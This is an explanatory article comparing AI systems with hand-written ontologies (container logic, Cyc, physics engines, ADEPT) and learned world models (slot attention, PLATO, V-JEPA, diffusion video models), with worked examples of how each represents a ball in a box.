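# Hardcoded Ontologies and Learned World Models in AI Systems

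## What is an ontology in an AI system, and what does it mean to hardcode one?

In artificial intelligence, an ontology is the set of things, properties and variables that a system uses to describe the world. A chess program's ontology includes pieces, squares and the side to move. A delivery robot's might include rooms, doors, parcels and a battery level. The word comes from philosophy, where an ontology is a theory of what exists. Aristotle's, for example, had basic categories such as substance and quality. Computer scientists borrowed the word for models of particular domains. In *Ontology*, an encyclopedia entry for database specialists, Gruber (2009) describes an ontology as an artifact designed to model a domain, real or imaginary, using classes, attributes and relationships.

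Gruber's definition assumes that someone designed the ontology, but many AI systems now have one that nobody designed. If engineers choose and name the variables before training, the system has a hardcoded ontology. If they train a network on video or sensor readings and training determines which variables it uses, the ontology is learned. The choice affects how well the system predicts and whether designers can tell it what they want. People describe what they want in terms of objects such as balls and boxes, so something in the system has to correspond to those objects.

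The world model is the part of an AI system that represents the current state of the world and predicts the next one. An ontology alone makes no predictions. *World Models*, a survey of the field by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), uses a standard framework from reinforcement learning that includes states, actions, rewards, a transition rule and an observation rule. The state holds the facts at a given moment. The transition rule T gives the next state from the current state and the system's action. The observation rule O gives what the sensors register in a given state, which is usually only part of it. For example, when a camera points at a closed box, the image is the same whether or not there is a ball inside, so no rule that uses only the current image can predict what the camera will show when the lid opens. The state has to include the ball, based on earlier frames in which it was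 visible.

A world model's value depends on whether it captures what matters for prediction and control. It is not, as Zidan and colleagues put it, "a complete ontology of reality". The model always leaves some things out, and its ontology determines which ones.

### A ball in a box, written by hand

Suppose a robot's only job is to keep a ball in a box. In a hardcoded system, the designer writes a variable, in(ball, box), that is true or false at each moment. The specified goal (what the designers want, written as a function of variables in the world model) is then a single line: in(ball, box) is true at every moment.

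Davis, Marcus and Frazier-Logue, in *Commonsense Reasoning about Containers using Radically Incomplete Information*, built a system of this kind in formal logic. Their ontology has times, regions of space, objects, sets of objects, actions, and "histories", which record the region something occupies over time. Two of its laws are that distinct objects never overlap and that every object moves continuously. They use such laws to prove that an object inside a rigid closed container stays inside. Roughly, the container's cavity stays sealed, so a ball would have to pass through the wall to get out, and the ball and wall would then overlap. An automated theorem prover checked the result.

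The proof requires little information. The ball can be any size or material, the box can contain fifty other things, and someone can be tossing the box up and down. The proof also works in reverse, so if the ball was in the closed box earlier and is outside now, the box was not rigid.

The drawback is that the designers have to foresee the cases. In this ontology, objects last forever and cannot be cut in two or glued together. Davis and colleagues acknowledge that it suits solid objects but handles liquids poorly, since it can represent them only as collections of separate drops. If somebody saws the ball in half and takes one half away, in(ball, box) has no defined value. A designer could add a rule for halves, but the right rule depends on the kind of object. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995), which describes a much larger hand-written system, gives an example of a distinction that somebody had to think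 of and type in: half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table.

### The same ball in a learned model

A learned world model typically starts with an encoder, a network that turns observations into a latent state, which is a list of numbers. A second network, the predictor, takes that list (and the action, if there is one) and predicts missing or future latent states. Zidan and colleagues cite an influential early system by Ha and Schmidhuber, whose encoder compressed images of 64 by 64 pixels into 32 numbers. None of those numbers had a name, and if such a system represents that the ball is in the box, it does so as some pattern across the numbers.

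*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026), a study of one method for training encoders, gives a mathematical reason why a fact is represented by a pattern rather than a single number. The world has hidden variables z, such as positions and lighting. An unknown process g turns them into observations, x = g(z), much as graphics software renders a scene into an image. The encoder f should undo g. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) likewise defines learning a world model as approximately inverting the process that generates the data. Ideally f(g(z)) would equal z, but in the case the study of LeJEPA analyses, the best possible result is f(g(z)) = Qz, where Q is a rotation. The analysis involves a Gaussian distribution, the many-dimensional bell curve, which looks the same from every angle, so nothing in training favours one set of axes over another.

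A small example shows what that does to the variables. Let the ball have horizontal position x and height y, and let the code come out rotated by 45 degrees:

- first number = (x − y)/√2
- second number = (x + y)/√2

A ball at x = 3, y = 1 gets the code (1.41, 2.83). Moving it one unit to the right changes the code to (2.12, 3.54), so both numbers change even though only x did. The code preserves all the information and the distances, and the study proves that planning in the learned space has the same cost as planning with the true variables. But neither number is the height, and if the box is a rectangle in the original coordinates, "in the box" becomes a tilted rectangle whose boundaries nobody has specified. A second training run may well rotate the coordinates by a different angle.

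The height is still easy to recover by subtracting the first number from the second and dividing by √2. When nobody knows the formula, researchers can use a probe, which is a simple classifier, or a simple regression if the fact is a quantity. They fit it to latent states paired with known facts to test whether those facts can be read from the latent state. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) turns this practice into a definition. The latent state contains a model of a fact if passing the world through the camera, the encoder and then the probe always gives the same result as applying a modelling function, such as a person's judgement, directly to the world. This definition covers only the state and leaves out the transition rule.

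Their definition includes two conditions, without which it would be nearly empty. The probe must be simple, often just a weighted sum, because a complicated probe could work out the ball's position itself even if the network had not. An equally simple probe on the raw input must also fail, because otherwise the encoder has learned nothing that wasn't already easy to read from the input. Experimenters add their own controls. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) uses a separate probe for each physical variable and reports its error as a percentage of the error of a control with shuffled targets, so 100% means no better than the control. Even a good score shows only that the information can be read from the latent state. To test whether the network uses it, researchers alter the latent state and observe the effect on the output.

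### How much to build in

A prior, or inductive bias, is whatever makes a learner favour some explanations over others before it sees data. Every learner has one. Suppose a network trains on ten thousand clips in which someone shuts a ball in a box and opens the box within an hour, and the ball is always there. Both "the ball stays" and "the ball stays for an hour and then vanishes" fit all the clips. The network's prediction for a box that stays shut overnight must therefore depend partly on something other than the clips, such as its architecture or the way the training procedure searches for a solution. People who hardcode an ontology can at least read the priors they have chosen, while people who train a general network usually can't say exactly which priors they have chosen.

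Designers must decide how much to build in, and systems vary enormously. The heaviest priors are hand-written facts, like those in Cyc. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) gives an example in which an "ontologist" reads a sentence about a horse entering a barn while its head is still wet, and notices that the reader must know whose head it is. The ontologist records that horses have heads and barns do not, generalises this to animals, and adds that a thing with a head normally has only one and that two horses never share one.

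Physics engines, the simulators behind many video games, also hardcode objects, but they compute motion step by step from exact shapes and positions. This is powerful when those are known. Davis and colleagues describe a case that is awkward for simulation, in which someone shakes a closed can half full of sand. A pure simulation needs the shape and starting position of every grain to conclude that the sand stays in the can. In the container logic, the proof about the ball is enough to establish this.

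Object slots hardcode much less. The designer reserves, for example, eight parts of the latent state for eight objects, and training determines what goes into each. The network must therefore represent a scene as a small number of separate things, but the slots have no labels such as "ball". A designer who wants to express in(ball, box) still has to find out which slots represent the ball and the box.

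Other priors do not involve objects. A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every place in an image, so if the ball moves left, the filter's response moves left with it. Because of this symmetry, the network does not have to learn separately what a ball looks like in each corner. The filter covers only a few neighbouring pixels, so it also builds in locality, the assumption that nearby things are most relevant to each other. Smoothness is an even weaker assumption, that a small change in the scene should make a small change in the prediction.

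General networks trained on raw data have the least hardcoding. Some predict future pixels, while V-JEPA, a video model from Meta, hides parts of a video and predicts their latent states. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, place it between hand-coded models and pixel predictors because it predicts in an abstract representation, as hand-coded models do, but learns that representation. Its designers still chose what to hide, what to predict, the frame rate and the videos, and Garrido and colleagues say only that the model does without "strong prior information".

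### Where the dispute comes from

In 1978 the AI researcher Patrick Hayes proposed that a committee write down, in logic, everything ordinary people know about the physical world, with each member taking a cluster of concepts such as liquids or support. Many people admired the plan, but almost nobody followed it, and the committee never met. Gruber notes that by the 1980s AI researchers were using "ontology" to mean this kind of theory of a modelled world.

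Lenat began Cyc in 1984, arguing that a program cannot learn much, or understand language, until it already knows a good deal, so people would have to enter the first million facts by hand. Cyc had about a million axioms by 1995 and, according to Lenat and Marcus, tens of millions by 2023, after 2,000 person-years of work. They value it above all because it can show every step behind an answer and the origin of each fact. They also report that Cyc's general theorem prover timed out on more than a million queries in a row, and that the team eventually switched it off and relied on over 1,100 specialised reasoners. Liu (2025), in *Obituary for Cyc*, puts the cost at $200 million and judges the project a failure because the breakthrough that Lenat kept predicting never came. Cyc's history is strong evidence against trying to write down all of common sense, but much weaker evidence against a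 small hardcoded ontology in a domain that people already understand, such as rigid boxes.

A different argument for building knowledge into AI systems came from developmental psychology. According to the core knowledge hypothesis, humans have innate or early-developing systems for representing objects, space, number and other agents, which evolved long ago. Much of the evidence comes from violation-of-expectation experiments. An experimenter shows an infant two similar scenes, one of them physically impossible, and treats longer looking at the impossible one as a sign of surprise. Infants might simply prefer one display, so experimenters usually run habituation trials first to make that explanation less likely.

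The test can be applied to AI models with little change. Researchers make pairs of videos that match except for one event. In one video, for example, a ball rolls behind a screen and comes out again, and in the other it never comes out. As each video plays, the model predicts the latent states of the coming frames, and the researchers measure its "surprise", which is the distance between the prediction and the encoding of what actually appears. The model gets a pair right if its surprise is greater for the impossible video, so guessing scores 50%. Garrido and colleagues tested models that only output text by showing them both videos and asking which was impossible. They also ran untrained networks on the same videos, because some test sets contain superficial cues that lift even these networks above 50%.

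The method is attractive because it needs no named variables, so a model can pass without anyone knowing where its latent state represents the ball. Garrido and colleagues conclude from V-JEPA's results that a network can acquire expectations such as object permanence (that a thing still exists when it is out of sight) without hardwired core knowledge. Their conclusion, if right, applies to networks and leaves open how infants acquire these expectations.

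The best-known argument against building in knowledge is about computing power. In his short essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) reviews seventy years of AI research and finds the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers build in what they know, which helps for a while, but then progress stalls and a general method using far more computation overtakes their approach. Sutton argues that designers should stop trying to build in things like space, objects and symmetries, and should build in only the methods that can discover them.

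The history is hard to dispute, but the essay is less absolute than its reputation. Sutton grants that modern vision networks still use convolution and "certain kinds of invariances", which are symmetries built in by people. More importantly, the cases Sutton cites had a measure of success that did not depend on the system's own variables. The rules of chess, for example, define checkmate regardless of what happens inside the program. The goal "keep the ball in the box" has no such external definition, so a designer who gives up in(ball, box) for better predictions has to find another way to make the goal refer to the actual ball. This problem is known as ontology identification.

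## How do systems with built-in objects and physics work?

Designers who hardcode objects must also decide how much else to hardcode. They can write the laws of motion too, as in a physics engine. They can name the objects and have a language model write the laws as code, or supply the objects and train a network to predict how they affect one another. With slot attention, they only set aside slots for objects, and the model learns to fill them. Most of the models below date from 2013 to 2022, so their scores are outdated, but researchers still build on these designs.

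### Physics engines

At each small time step, a physics engine adds up the forces on every body in the scene, moves the bodies and works out any collisions. In *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*, Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013) proposed that people understand physical scenes with an "intuitive physics engine", a rough mental version of this software. To estimate whether a tower of blocks will fall, their model runs the engine many times from slightly different starting positions, because the exact position of each block is uncertain. If the tower falls in 70 runs out of 100, the estimated chance of a fall is 70%. The model fitted people's responses, including several illusions and biases, in five different tasks.

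Designers chose all of the model's physics, and the model learns none of it from data. According to *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), an engine of this kind represents objects with mass, elasticity and surface friction, and forces such as gravity, friction and the impulses from collisions. The model ran on the Open Dynamics Engine, which, as *Life and Understanding* explains, simulates rigid bodies, so the model cannot represent a spilt glass of water. Researchers have to change the engine to add other kinds of material. *Modeling human intuitions about liquid flow with particle-based simulation* replaces rigid bodies with particles, an approach that can also cover gases, heaps of sand and mashed potatoes.

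Psychologists still disagree about whether people have a mental physics engine. In *Modeling the Object Representations Underlying Human Physical Reasoning*, Gizdov, Procopio and colleagues (2026) call mental simulation a prominent view, but also list rival accounts based on heuristics, logical rules and qualitative reasoning, and cite recent evidence that people may mix simulation with abstraction. An AI system can use a physics engine whether or not the brain does.

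### ADEPT: following a ball behind a screen

The 2013 model requires a person to specify which objects are in the scene. *Modeling Expectation Violation in Intuitive Physics with Coarse Probabilistic Object Representations* (Smith, Mei and colleagues, 2019) introduces ADEPT, a system that starts from video instead. One network outlines the objects in each frame, and a second estimates each object's type, size, location, velocity and rotation. ADEPT then passes these estimates to a particle filter, a standard tracking method that keeps many guesses about the world at once. Each guess, or particle, is a complete list of objects with their positions and velocities, weighted by how well it has matched the video so far.

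Suppose a ball has just rolled behind a screen. When the next frame arrives, ADEPT makes one update:

1. The perception networks process the frame. They report a screen and no ball.
2. The physics engine moves every particle forward by one step, with some randomness. In most particles the ball is now a little further along behind the screen. In a very few, the engine deletes the ball or gives it a new velocity at random.
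3. ADEPT compares each particle with the frame. Where the ball is behind the screen, the particle keeps its weight, because the screen would hide the ball. Where the ball has already come out, the particle predicts something that isn't in the frame, and its weight falls.
4. ADEPT draws a new set of particles, copying those with high weights and dropping most of those with low ones.

The particles also give a measure of surprise:

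surprise = −log Σₘ wₘ p(o | sₘ)

Here o is the output of the perception networks, sₘ is particle m after step 2, and wₘ is its weight before the new frame. The sum is the probability that ADEPT assigned to what actually appeared.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the ball emerges now in particles with 99% of the weight, and has stopped or vanished in the other 1%. The likelihood of the frame is 0.9 for a particle that matches it and 0.001 for one that doesn't. If the ball emerges, the sum is about 0.89 and the surprise is about 0.1. If it doesn't, the sum is 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.9, or about 0.01, and the surprise is 4.6. About 90% of the weight then moves to the particles in which the ball has stopped or vanished. If the screen drops and there is nothing behind it, the particles with a stopped ball lose their weight too.

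This recovery depends on the random changes in step 2. Under strict physics, the ball would never disappear from any particle, so after an impossible event every particle would be wrong and the filter could not recover. Smith and colleagues therefore gave physically impossible changes a small probability in the laws of motion. They allowed only two kinds: an object can appear or disappear, and its velocity can change.

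Training affects only ADEPT's perception networks, which Smith and colleagues trained on 1,000 videos of moving objects, with no collisions or impossible events. Object permanence and solidity come from the physics engine and the tracking rules. Xie and Alanwar (2026) write in *Tracking Is Not Permanence* that ADEPT keeps hidden objects "by construction". Its test results therefore can't show that a system can learn these principles, but they do show that the principles can work on video when perception is approximate. Across eight kinds of impossible event, Smith and colleagues found that ADEPT gave the higher surprise score to the impossible video in 79% of pairs on average. It scored above chance on all eight kinds and near the level of human volunteers on six.

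ADEPT deliberately uses crude shapes. It represents large, thin objects as flat boxes and everything else, including a toy truck or a boot, as an ellipsoid. This lets it handle kinds of object that were not in its training videos. People may simplify shapes similarly. Gizdov and colleagues used data from 178 people who pressed a key when they thought a moving shape had hit a stationary one that had disappeared from view. When the true collision time was the same, people responded about 31 milliseconds earlier if a hollow side faced the moving shape than if a bulging side did, as if they had partly filled in the hollow.

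Filling in hollows is a poor choice for tasks that involve containers. An ellipsoid has no inside, so ADEPT's vocabulary cannot express that a ball is in a box. It also has no event for an object breaking in two, so the filter could only treat a break as a new object appearing from nowhere. If the outlining network marked a shadow as an object, the engine would give it a solid body.

Smith and colleagues also describe failures with ordinary solid objects. In one test, an object ends up on the wrong side of a solid wall. The perception network locates it correctly, but ADEPT still gives a low surprise score because it compares particles with the frame by straight-line distance, ignoring the wall. The two sides of the wall are close together, so the filter treats the difference as a small perception error. In another test, a screen rotates through an object, but the perception network underestimates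 how far the screen has turned. The particles therefore keep the object underneath the screen, and ADEPT misses the impossible event.

### World models written as programs

A program can also serve as the transition rule. For a ball in a box, it might be this short:

```
def next_state(state, action):
    if action == "tip box" and state.lid == "open":
        state.ball_location = "floor"
    return state
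```

Programmers have written world models like this since the early days of AI. In several systems from 2025 and 2026, a language model writes the program instead. The system first records what happens in its environment as a list of states, actions and next states. It gives some of these records to the language model, prompts it to write code that reproduces them, then runs the code on the records. When a prediction is wrong, the language model gets the failed case and revises the code. Once the program fits the records, a planner can use it to try out actions before taking any.

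In a long program of this sort, one wrong rule can spoil every later prediction. PoE-World, a 2025 system tested on the Atari games *Pong* and *Montezuma's Revenge*, uses many small programs instead. Each program gives probabilities for some part of what happens next. The system raises each program's probabilities to a power fitted to the data, then multiplies the results together. Suppose one program gives a ball a 90% chance of carrying straight on and a 10% chance of bouncing, and another gives 20% and 80%. If their powers are 1 and 2, the products are 0.9 × 0.2² = 0.036 and 0.1 × 0.8² = 0.064, so the combined chance of a bounce is 0.064 / (0.036 + 0.064) = 64%. A bad rule can be given a power near zero, which removes almost all of its effect without changing the other programs.

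Designers of these systems typically fix the programming language, the test that the code must pass, and the format of the state, which is usually a list of objects with types, positions and other attributes. The language model writes the laws as code. It may also add variables, such as a flag for whether the player holds a key, so the ontology need not be entirely hardcoded. Unlike the numbers in a latent state, these variables have names that a person can read. But a variable called `ball_in_box` can still be wrong if the code that updates it is wrong, and a program can pass every test on the recorded cases and still get a new case wrong.

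Things outside the object list are harder to model. If the list has no entry for water, the code can describe a leak only through its effects on listed objects. A language model could write a rule for sawing a ball in half, probably more easily than designers could have foreseen the need for one, but the format must allow one object to become two. The program can't account for a shadow that isn't in the state, even if something in the environment reacts to light.

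### Networks over object graphs, and PLATO

An object-graph network also starts with a list of objects, but it learns the laws as network weights and not as readable code. Each object is a node with a list of numbers attached, and each pair of objects that may interact has an edge. In a simple version, one update has two parts:

- effect of object j on object i: eᵢⱼ = f(vᵢ, vⱼ)
- new numbers for object i: vᵢ′ = g(vᵢ, Σⱼ eᵢⱼ)

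Here vᵢ holds the numbers for object i, and f and g are networks. The same f applies to every pair, so what it learns about two colliding balls carries over to any other two balls in the scene. Designers specify how the scene is divided into objects and that objects affect each other in pairs, but the networks have to learn everything about gravity, bouncing and support from training. Smith and colleagues place these networks between physics engines and networks that learn directly from pixels.

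*Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology* (Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues, 2022) describes PLATO, a model that used this idea. The simulator that made the videos also supplied masks showing which pixels belonged to which object. An encoder turned each masked object into a code of 16 numbers, for up to eight objects including the floor. A second network had a separate memory for each object. At each step, it computed the effects between pairs of objects, combined them and predicted every object's next code.

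When a ball rolls behind a screen, its mask becomes empty, and so does its current code. The memory for the ball's slot still holds the earlier codes, which the network can use to predict where and when the ball should reappear. When the ball reappears, the simulator's masks put it back in the same slot, so PLATO never has to infer that it is the same ball.

The training set had 300,000 two-second computer-generated videos in which blocks and balls rolled, collided, fell into containers or disappeared behind a curtain. Piloto and colleagues give the total length as 52 days in their main text, but the clips add up to just under seven days, which matches the figure in their methods section. They also report good results after 28 hours of video, but only the network that predicts motion was trained on that smaller amount. The encoder had already trained on frames from all 300,000 videos.

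To test whether object codes mattered, the researchers built a version that represented the whole scene with one code of 128 numbers, the same total as PLATO's eight codes. Its predictor had about four million more parameters than PLATO's. The table gives the percentage of tests in which each model's surprise was higher for the impossible videos, averaged over five training runs.

| Concept | What happens in an impossible video | PLATO | Single scene code |
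|---|---|---|---|
| Continuity | A ball gets from one pillar to the next without crossing the gap | 89% | 71% |
| Directional inertia | A ball bounces off a block in the wrong direction | 73% | 69% |
| Solidity | A block falls through a container and the floor | 72% | 50% |
| Object persistence | A plank lands flat, as if the object under it had gone | 68% | 51% |
| Unchangeableness | Objects trade places behind a curtain | 66% | 49% |

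The single-code version was at chance on three of the five concepts, so the difference is large. But that version also got no masks and no tracking, so the comparison changes both the format of the latent state and the information that goes into it. Piloto and colleagues partly address this. PLATO failed the tests when its motion predictor was untrained, even though it still had the masks, and they cite earlier work in which a model with masks but no processing of relations between objects also failed. So masks alone don't explain the result, although they may well be necessary for it.

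In preliminary experiments, the gap was considerably smaller when the training videos looked more like the tests. Piloto and colleagues suggest that object codes mainly help a network generalise, by steering it away from explanations tied to particular scenes. Consistent with this, PLATO scored between 77% and 97% on three of ADEPT's tests without retraining, even though the tests included unfamiliar objects such as rabbits and bowling pins.

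PLATO's limits come from its masks. It has no slot for a ninth object. Water would need a mask, and somebody would have to decide whether a splash is one object or many. If a ball broke, the simulator's programmers would have to choose which half kept the old slot. A shadow on the floor would become part of the floor's code, so the network would have to predict it as a change in the floor.

### Slot attention

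Slot attention removes the need for masks. Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020), in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, designed it for still images. A convolutional network first turns an image into a grid of feature vectors, one for each small patch, with information about the patch's position. The method also creates a fixed number of slots and fills them with random numbers from a shared distribution. It then repeats the following calculation, usually three times:

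- score: Mᵢⱼ = k(xᵢ) · q(sⱼ) / √D
- share: aᵢⱼ = exp(Mᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(Mᵢₗ), summing over the slots
- weight: wᵢⱼ = aᵢⱼ / Σₗ aₗⱼ, summing over the patches
- update: uⱼ = Σᵢ wᵢⱼ v(xᵢ)
- new slot: sⱼ ← GRU(sⱼ, uⱼ)

In these equations xᵢ is the vector for patch i and sⱼ is slot j. The functions k, q and v are learned linear maps that put patches and slots into a common space with D dimensions. The score is high when a patch resembles what the slot already holds. The GRU is a small learned network that decides how much of a slot's old contents to keep. (Locatello and colleagues usually add another small network after it.)

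The slots compete in the second line. Each patch has a total share of 1 to divide among the slots, so if one slot takes more of a patch, the others get less. Here is one round with two slots and three patches, using invented scores:

| Patch | Scores for slots A and B | Shares for slots A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Left half of ball | 2 and 0 | 0.88 and 0.12 |
| Right half of ball | 1 and 0 | 0.73 and 0.27 |
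| Box | 0 and 1 | 0.27 and 0.73 |

Slot A's shares add up to 1.88. Dividing by that total gives the three patches weights of 0.47, 0.39 and 0.14, so 86% of A's update comes from the ball. Similarly, 65% of B's update comes from the box. After the update A resembles the ball more closely, which typically raises its scores for the ball's patches in the next round. Locatello and colleagues saw this pattern in their trained model, where a slot still covered parts of several objects after one round but had begun to specialise by the second. When they changed the calculation so that slots no longer competed for patches, performance dropped sharply.

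The model learns by rebuilding the image and comparing the result with the original. To rebuild it, a decoder turns each slot into a partial picture with its own mask, then combines the pictures. This is usually easier if each slot describes one object. On simple computer-generated scenes with up to six objects, the model scored 98.8% for grouping pixels into objects, where 0% is random and 100% is perfect, ignoring the background. It also worked on scenes with up to ten objects after the researchers added more slots.

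The designers fix the number of slots, their common format, the competition among them and the rule that each slot produces its own part of the picture. Training determines what the slots contain. Because the slots start with random values, the same ball may be in slot 2 on one run and slot 5 on the next.

The equations contain no term for objects, either. Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that the method "does not know about objects per-se" and could just as well group pixels by colour or region. In one of five training runs on a dataset of simple block shapes, it cut the images into stripes. It usually spread the background over all the slots. A puddle or a shadow can end up in its own slot, share one with a nearby object or be grouped with the background, depending on what makes the image easiest to rebuild.

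### Finding objects in photographs

The original method does badly on photographs because its slots tend to settle on blocks of neighbouring pixels instead of objects, a failure known as slot collapse. *Object-Centric Pretraining via Target Encoder Bootstrapping* (Đukić, Lebailly and Tuytelaars, 2025) describes the usual remedy, which a system called DINOSAUR introduced in 2022. DINOSAUR reconstructs the features that a large pretrained vision network computes from the photograph, rather than the pixels. These features already reflect what things are, so patches of the same object are easier to group. The standard way to make built-in slots work on real images therefore relies on a learned representation that has no slots.

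Keeping the pretrained network frozen also limits what the slots can learn. Đukić and colleagues cite an experiment in which performance stopped improving after about 16,000 images. In their own system, OCEBO, the network that supplies the features improves along with the slots. Its features are close to noise at first, so OCEBO trains only on patches that the network can match between two altered copies of the same photograph. With 241,000 training images, OCEBO found objects about as well as systems whose frozen networks had trained on as many as 142 million.

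These scores are still far from those on artificial scenes. Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues (2026), in *Object-Centric Learning for Part-Whole Hierarchies*, trained DINOSAUR on a standard set of everyday photographs and got a grouping score of 40% with seven slots but only 20% with 35, because the extra slots split objects into pieces. On a second set of photographs, 35 slots did better than seven under a different measure, which is how well the best mask overlaps each labelled object. The right number of slots thus depends on what the labellers counted as an object.

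Two models also try to represent the parts of objects. One finds objects first and then runs slot attention again inside each of them. The other finds parts first and groups them into objects. When either model found a labelled part and a matching object, it connected the two correctly at least 96% of the time. But the models located only about 2% of the labelled parts, and fewer than 1% qualified for the accuracy test. The high accuracy is therefore very weak evidence of how well the models handle parts in general.

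More slots or more levels probably won't fix this on their own. A chair is one object, or a back, a seat and four legs, or dozens of surfaces and edges. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues point out that training a model only to rebuild its input doesn't favor the division people have in mind. They suggest adding information from language, touch or motion. Video, for example, can show that a chair's legs move with its seat when somebody picks it up.

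## How do systems learn a world model without built-in objects?

Designers can also choose what a network has to predict without building in objects. Some networks predict the latent states of hidden parts of a video, some generate the next frames, and some predict what an agent needs to choose actions. If a network learns to represent a ball, it does so because this reduced its prediction error.

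### Predicting latent states: V-JEPA

Bardes, Garrido and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video*, introduced V-JEPA, which learns by filling gaps in short clips. One training step goes like this:

1. The program takes every fourth frame of a video until it has 16, which cover about three seconds. It cuts them into 1,568 patches, each 16 by 16 pixels and two frames long.
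2. It picks several rectangles and removes every patch inside them, in all 16 frames. On average this hides about 90% of the clip.
3. The encoder turns each remaining patch into a vector (a list of numbers), taking the other visible patches into account.
4. The predictor takes these vectors and the positions of the missing patches, and outputs a vector for each missing patch.
5. A second copy of the encoder, the target encoder, processes the whole clip. The program compares its vectors for the missing patches with the predictor's.

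The result of the comparison is the loss, the number that training reduces:

loss = ‖P(E(x), Δ) − sg(Ē(y))‖₁

Here x is the visible part of the clip, y the hidden part and Δ the positions of the missing patches. E is the encoder, P the predictor and Ē the target encoder. The double bars denote the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of numbers. sg, for "stop gradient", means training does not adjust the target encoder to reduce the loss. The target encoder's weights are instead a running average of the encoder's, so they change more slowly.

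The slow copy is there to prevent collapse. If training could adjust both sides of the comparison freely, the encoder could output the same vector for every video, and the loss would be zero. Bardes and colleagues hypothesize that a slowly changing target lets the predictor stay close to optimal, so the encoder can reduce the loss further only by capturing more information about the clip. The slow copy is optional, though. In *Rethinking JEPA*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) first trained a target encoder on pixel prediction and then froze it. Their models outperformed V-JEPA 2, the 2025 successor to V-JEPA.

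Suppose a clip shows a ball rolling across a table and dropping into an open box, and one of the removed rectangles covers the box. The rectangle covers the same place in every frame, so the network can't copy the box from an earlier one. The visible patches show the ball rolling up to the edge of the rectangle. The predictor has to output a vector for hidden patches such as the one at the mouth of the box in frames 11 and 12. If its vector fits an empty opening but the target encoder's vector reflects a ball, the loss goes up. Over millions of clips, training therefore favours encoders that capture the ball's speed and direction.

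No component in this process is labelled "ball". A ball 30 pixels wide overlaps four to nine patches in a frame, and different ones as it rolls. PLATO's slots each follow an object, but a V-JEPA patch covers a fixed place in a fixed pair of frames. The designers hardcoded these places and times, and anything that ties the pieces of the ball together is a pattern across many vectors.

The training loss can affect where a model stores information in its latent state, so even the patch where the ball is may not be the best place to look for it. In *V-JEPA 2.1*, Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues (2026) noticed that V-JEPA 2's loss covered only hidden patches, so training did not push the network to keep local information in the vectors of visible ones. The network could use those vectors to store facts about the whole scene instead. When they added a loss for visible patches, a simple probe's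 overlap score for labelling which pixels belonged to what rose from 22% to 34%. But accuracy at recognising actions fell from 73% to 63%, and they recovered most of the lost accuracy only by also applying the losses to intermediate layers of the encoder.

### What predicting features leaves out

A network that predicts pixels is penalised for every error, including errors in details that nobody could predict. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of each blade of grass in a field and each leaf on a tree. V-JEPA predicts an encoding instead of pixels, so a detail that the target encoder leaves out has no effect on the loss. The path of a moving object is more predictable, and an encoding that captures it helps to predict other encodings.

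Bardes and colleagues tested this by training two networks of the same design on the same videos, one to predict pixels and the other to predict features. They then trained small classifiers on each network's representations. On a set of human actions that can often be recognised from objects in the scene, the feature predictor scored 73.7% and the pixel predictor 68.6%. On a set where recognition depends on motion, the scores were nearly equal, at 66.2% and 66.0%. The gap between V-JEPA and a pixel predictor was much wider on the physics tests that Garrido and colleagues used, although those two models also differed in their training videos.

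However, the loss doesn't specify which details are unimportant. A small, distant ball that bounces unpredictably might drop out of the latent state for the same reason as a leaf. In the container logic, the ball stays in the ontology however small it is, because a person included it.

Meta has also extended this method to sound. *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics* (Villar-Corrales, Rust and colleagues, 2026) describes JEP-AV, which encodes video and audio with one network. It predicts how closely each target vector matches a set of learned reference vectors, called prototypes, instead of predicting the target vectors directly. The prototypes are a little like categories, but training determines them and nobody names them.

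### Generating the next frames

Generative world models produce the video itself. Many use diffusion, which trains a network to remove noise. In one common version, the program mixes the true next frame x₁ with random noise x₀:

- noisy frame: x_τ = (1 − τ)x₀ + τx₁
- loss: ‖f(x_τ, τ, past frames, action) − (x₁ − x₀)‖²

The number τ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the clean frame), and the network f learns to predict the direction from noise to frame. If a pixel's noise value is 0.2 and its true value is 0.8, the network should predict 0.6. To generate a new frame, the program starts from noise and takes several steps in the predicted direction. Other systems convert each frame into discrete codes, or tokens, and predict the probability of each code, much as a language model does with words.

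Large systems typically compress the frames first and add the noise to the compressed version, as some models in NVIDIA's Cosmos family of video models do. These models also learn their latent states, but their compressor is trained to reconstruct the frames, so it has to keep far more detail about the grass than V-JEPA does.

One advantage is that a person can watch the predictions, or even act inside them. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) had a human player attempt 16 tasks inside several models of the video game *Minecraft*, using a mouse and keyboard as in the real game. The player completed 14 tasks in the researchers' own model, Dreamer 4, five in the large version of Oasis, and none in Lucid. The researchers chose the tasks, so the exact scores deserve some caution. In one of the failures, Oasis filled in large structures that nobody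 had built after the player had placed a few blocks. In the game's own code, blocks appear where a player puts them. Oasis seems to have learned something closer to "a few blocks usually become a building", which is often true in recordings of people playing.

Google DeepMind's Genie 3 generates more varied scenes but accepts only camera movements and one general "interact" button, so Hafner and colleagues could not include it.

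A much smaller pixel predictor shows how to find an object in a model that has no component for objects. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) trained a network on pairs of video frames less than half a second apart. The network receives the whole first frame and 10% of the patches of the second, and predicts the rest. It gets the appearance of things from the first frame and their motion from the patches of the second.

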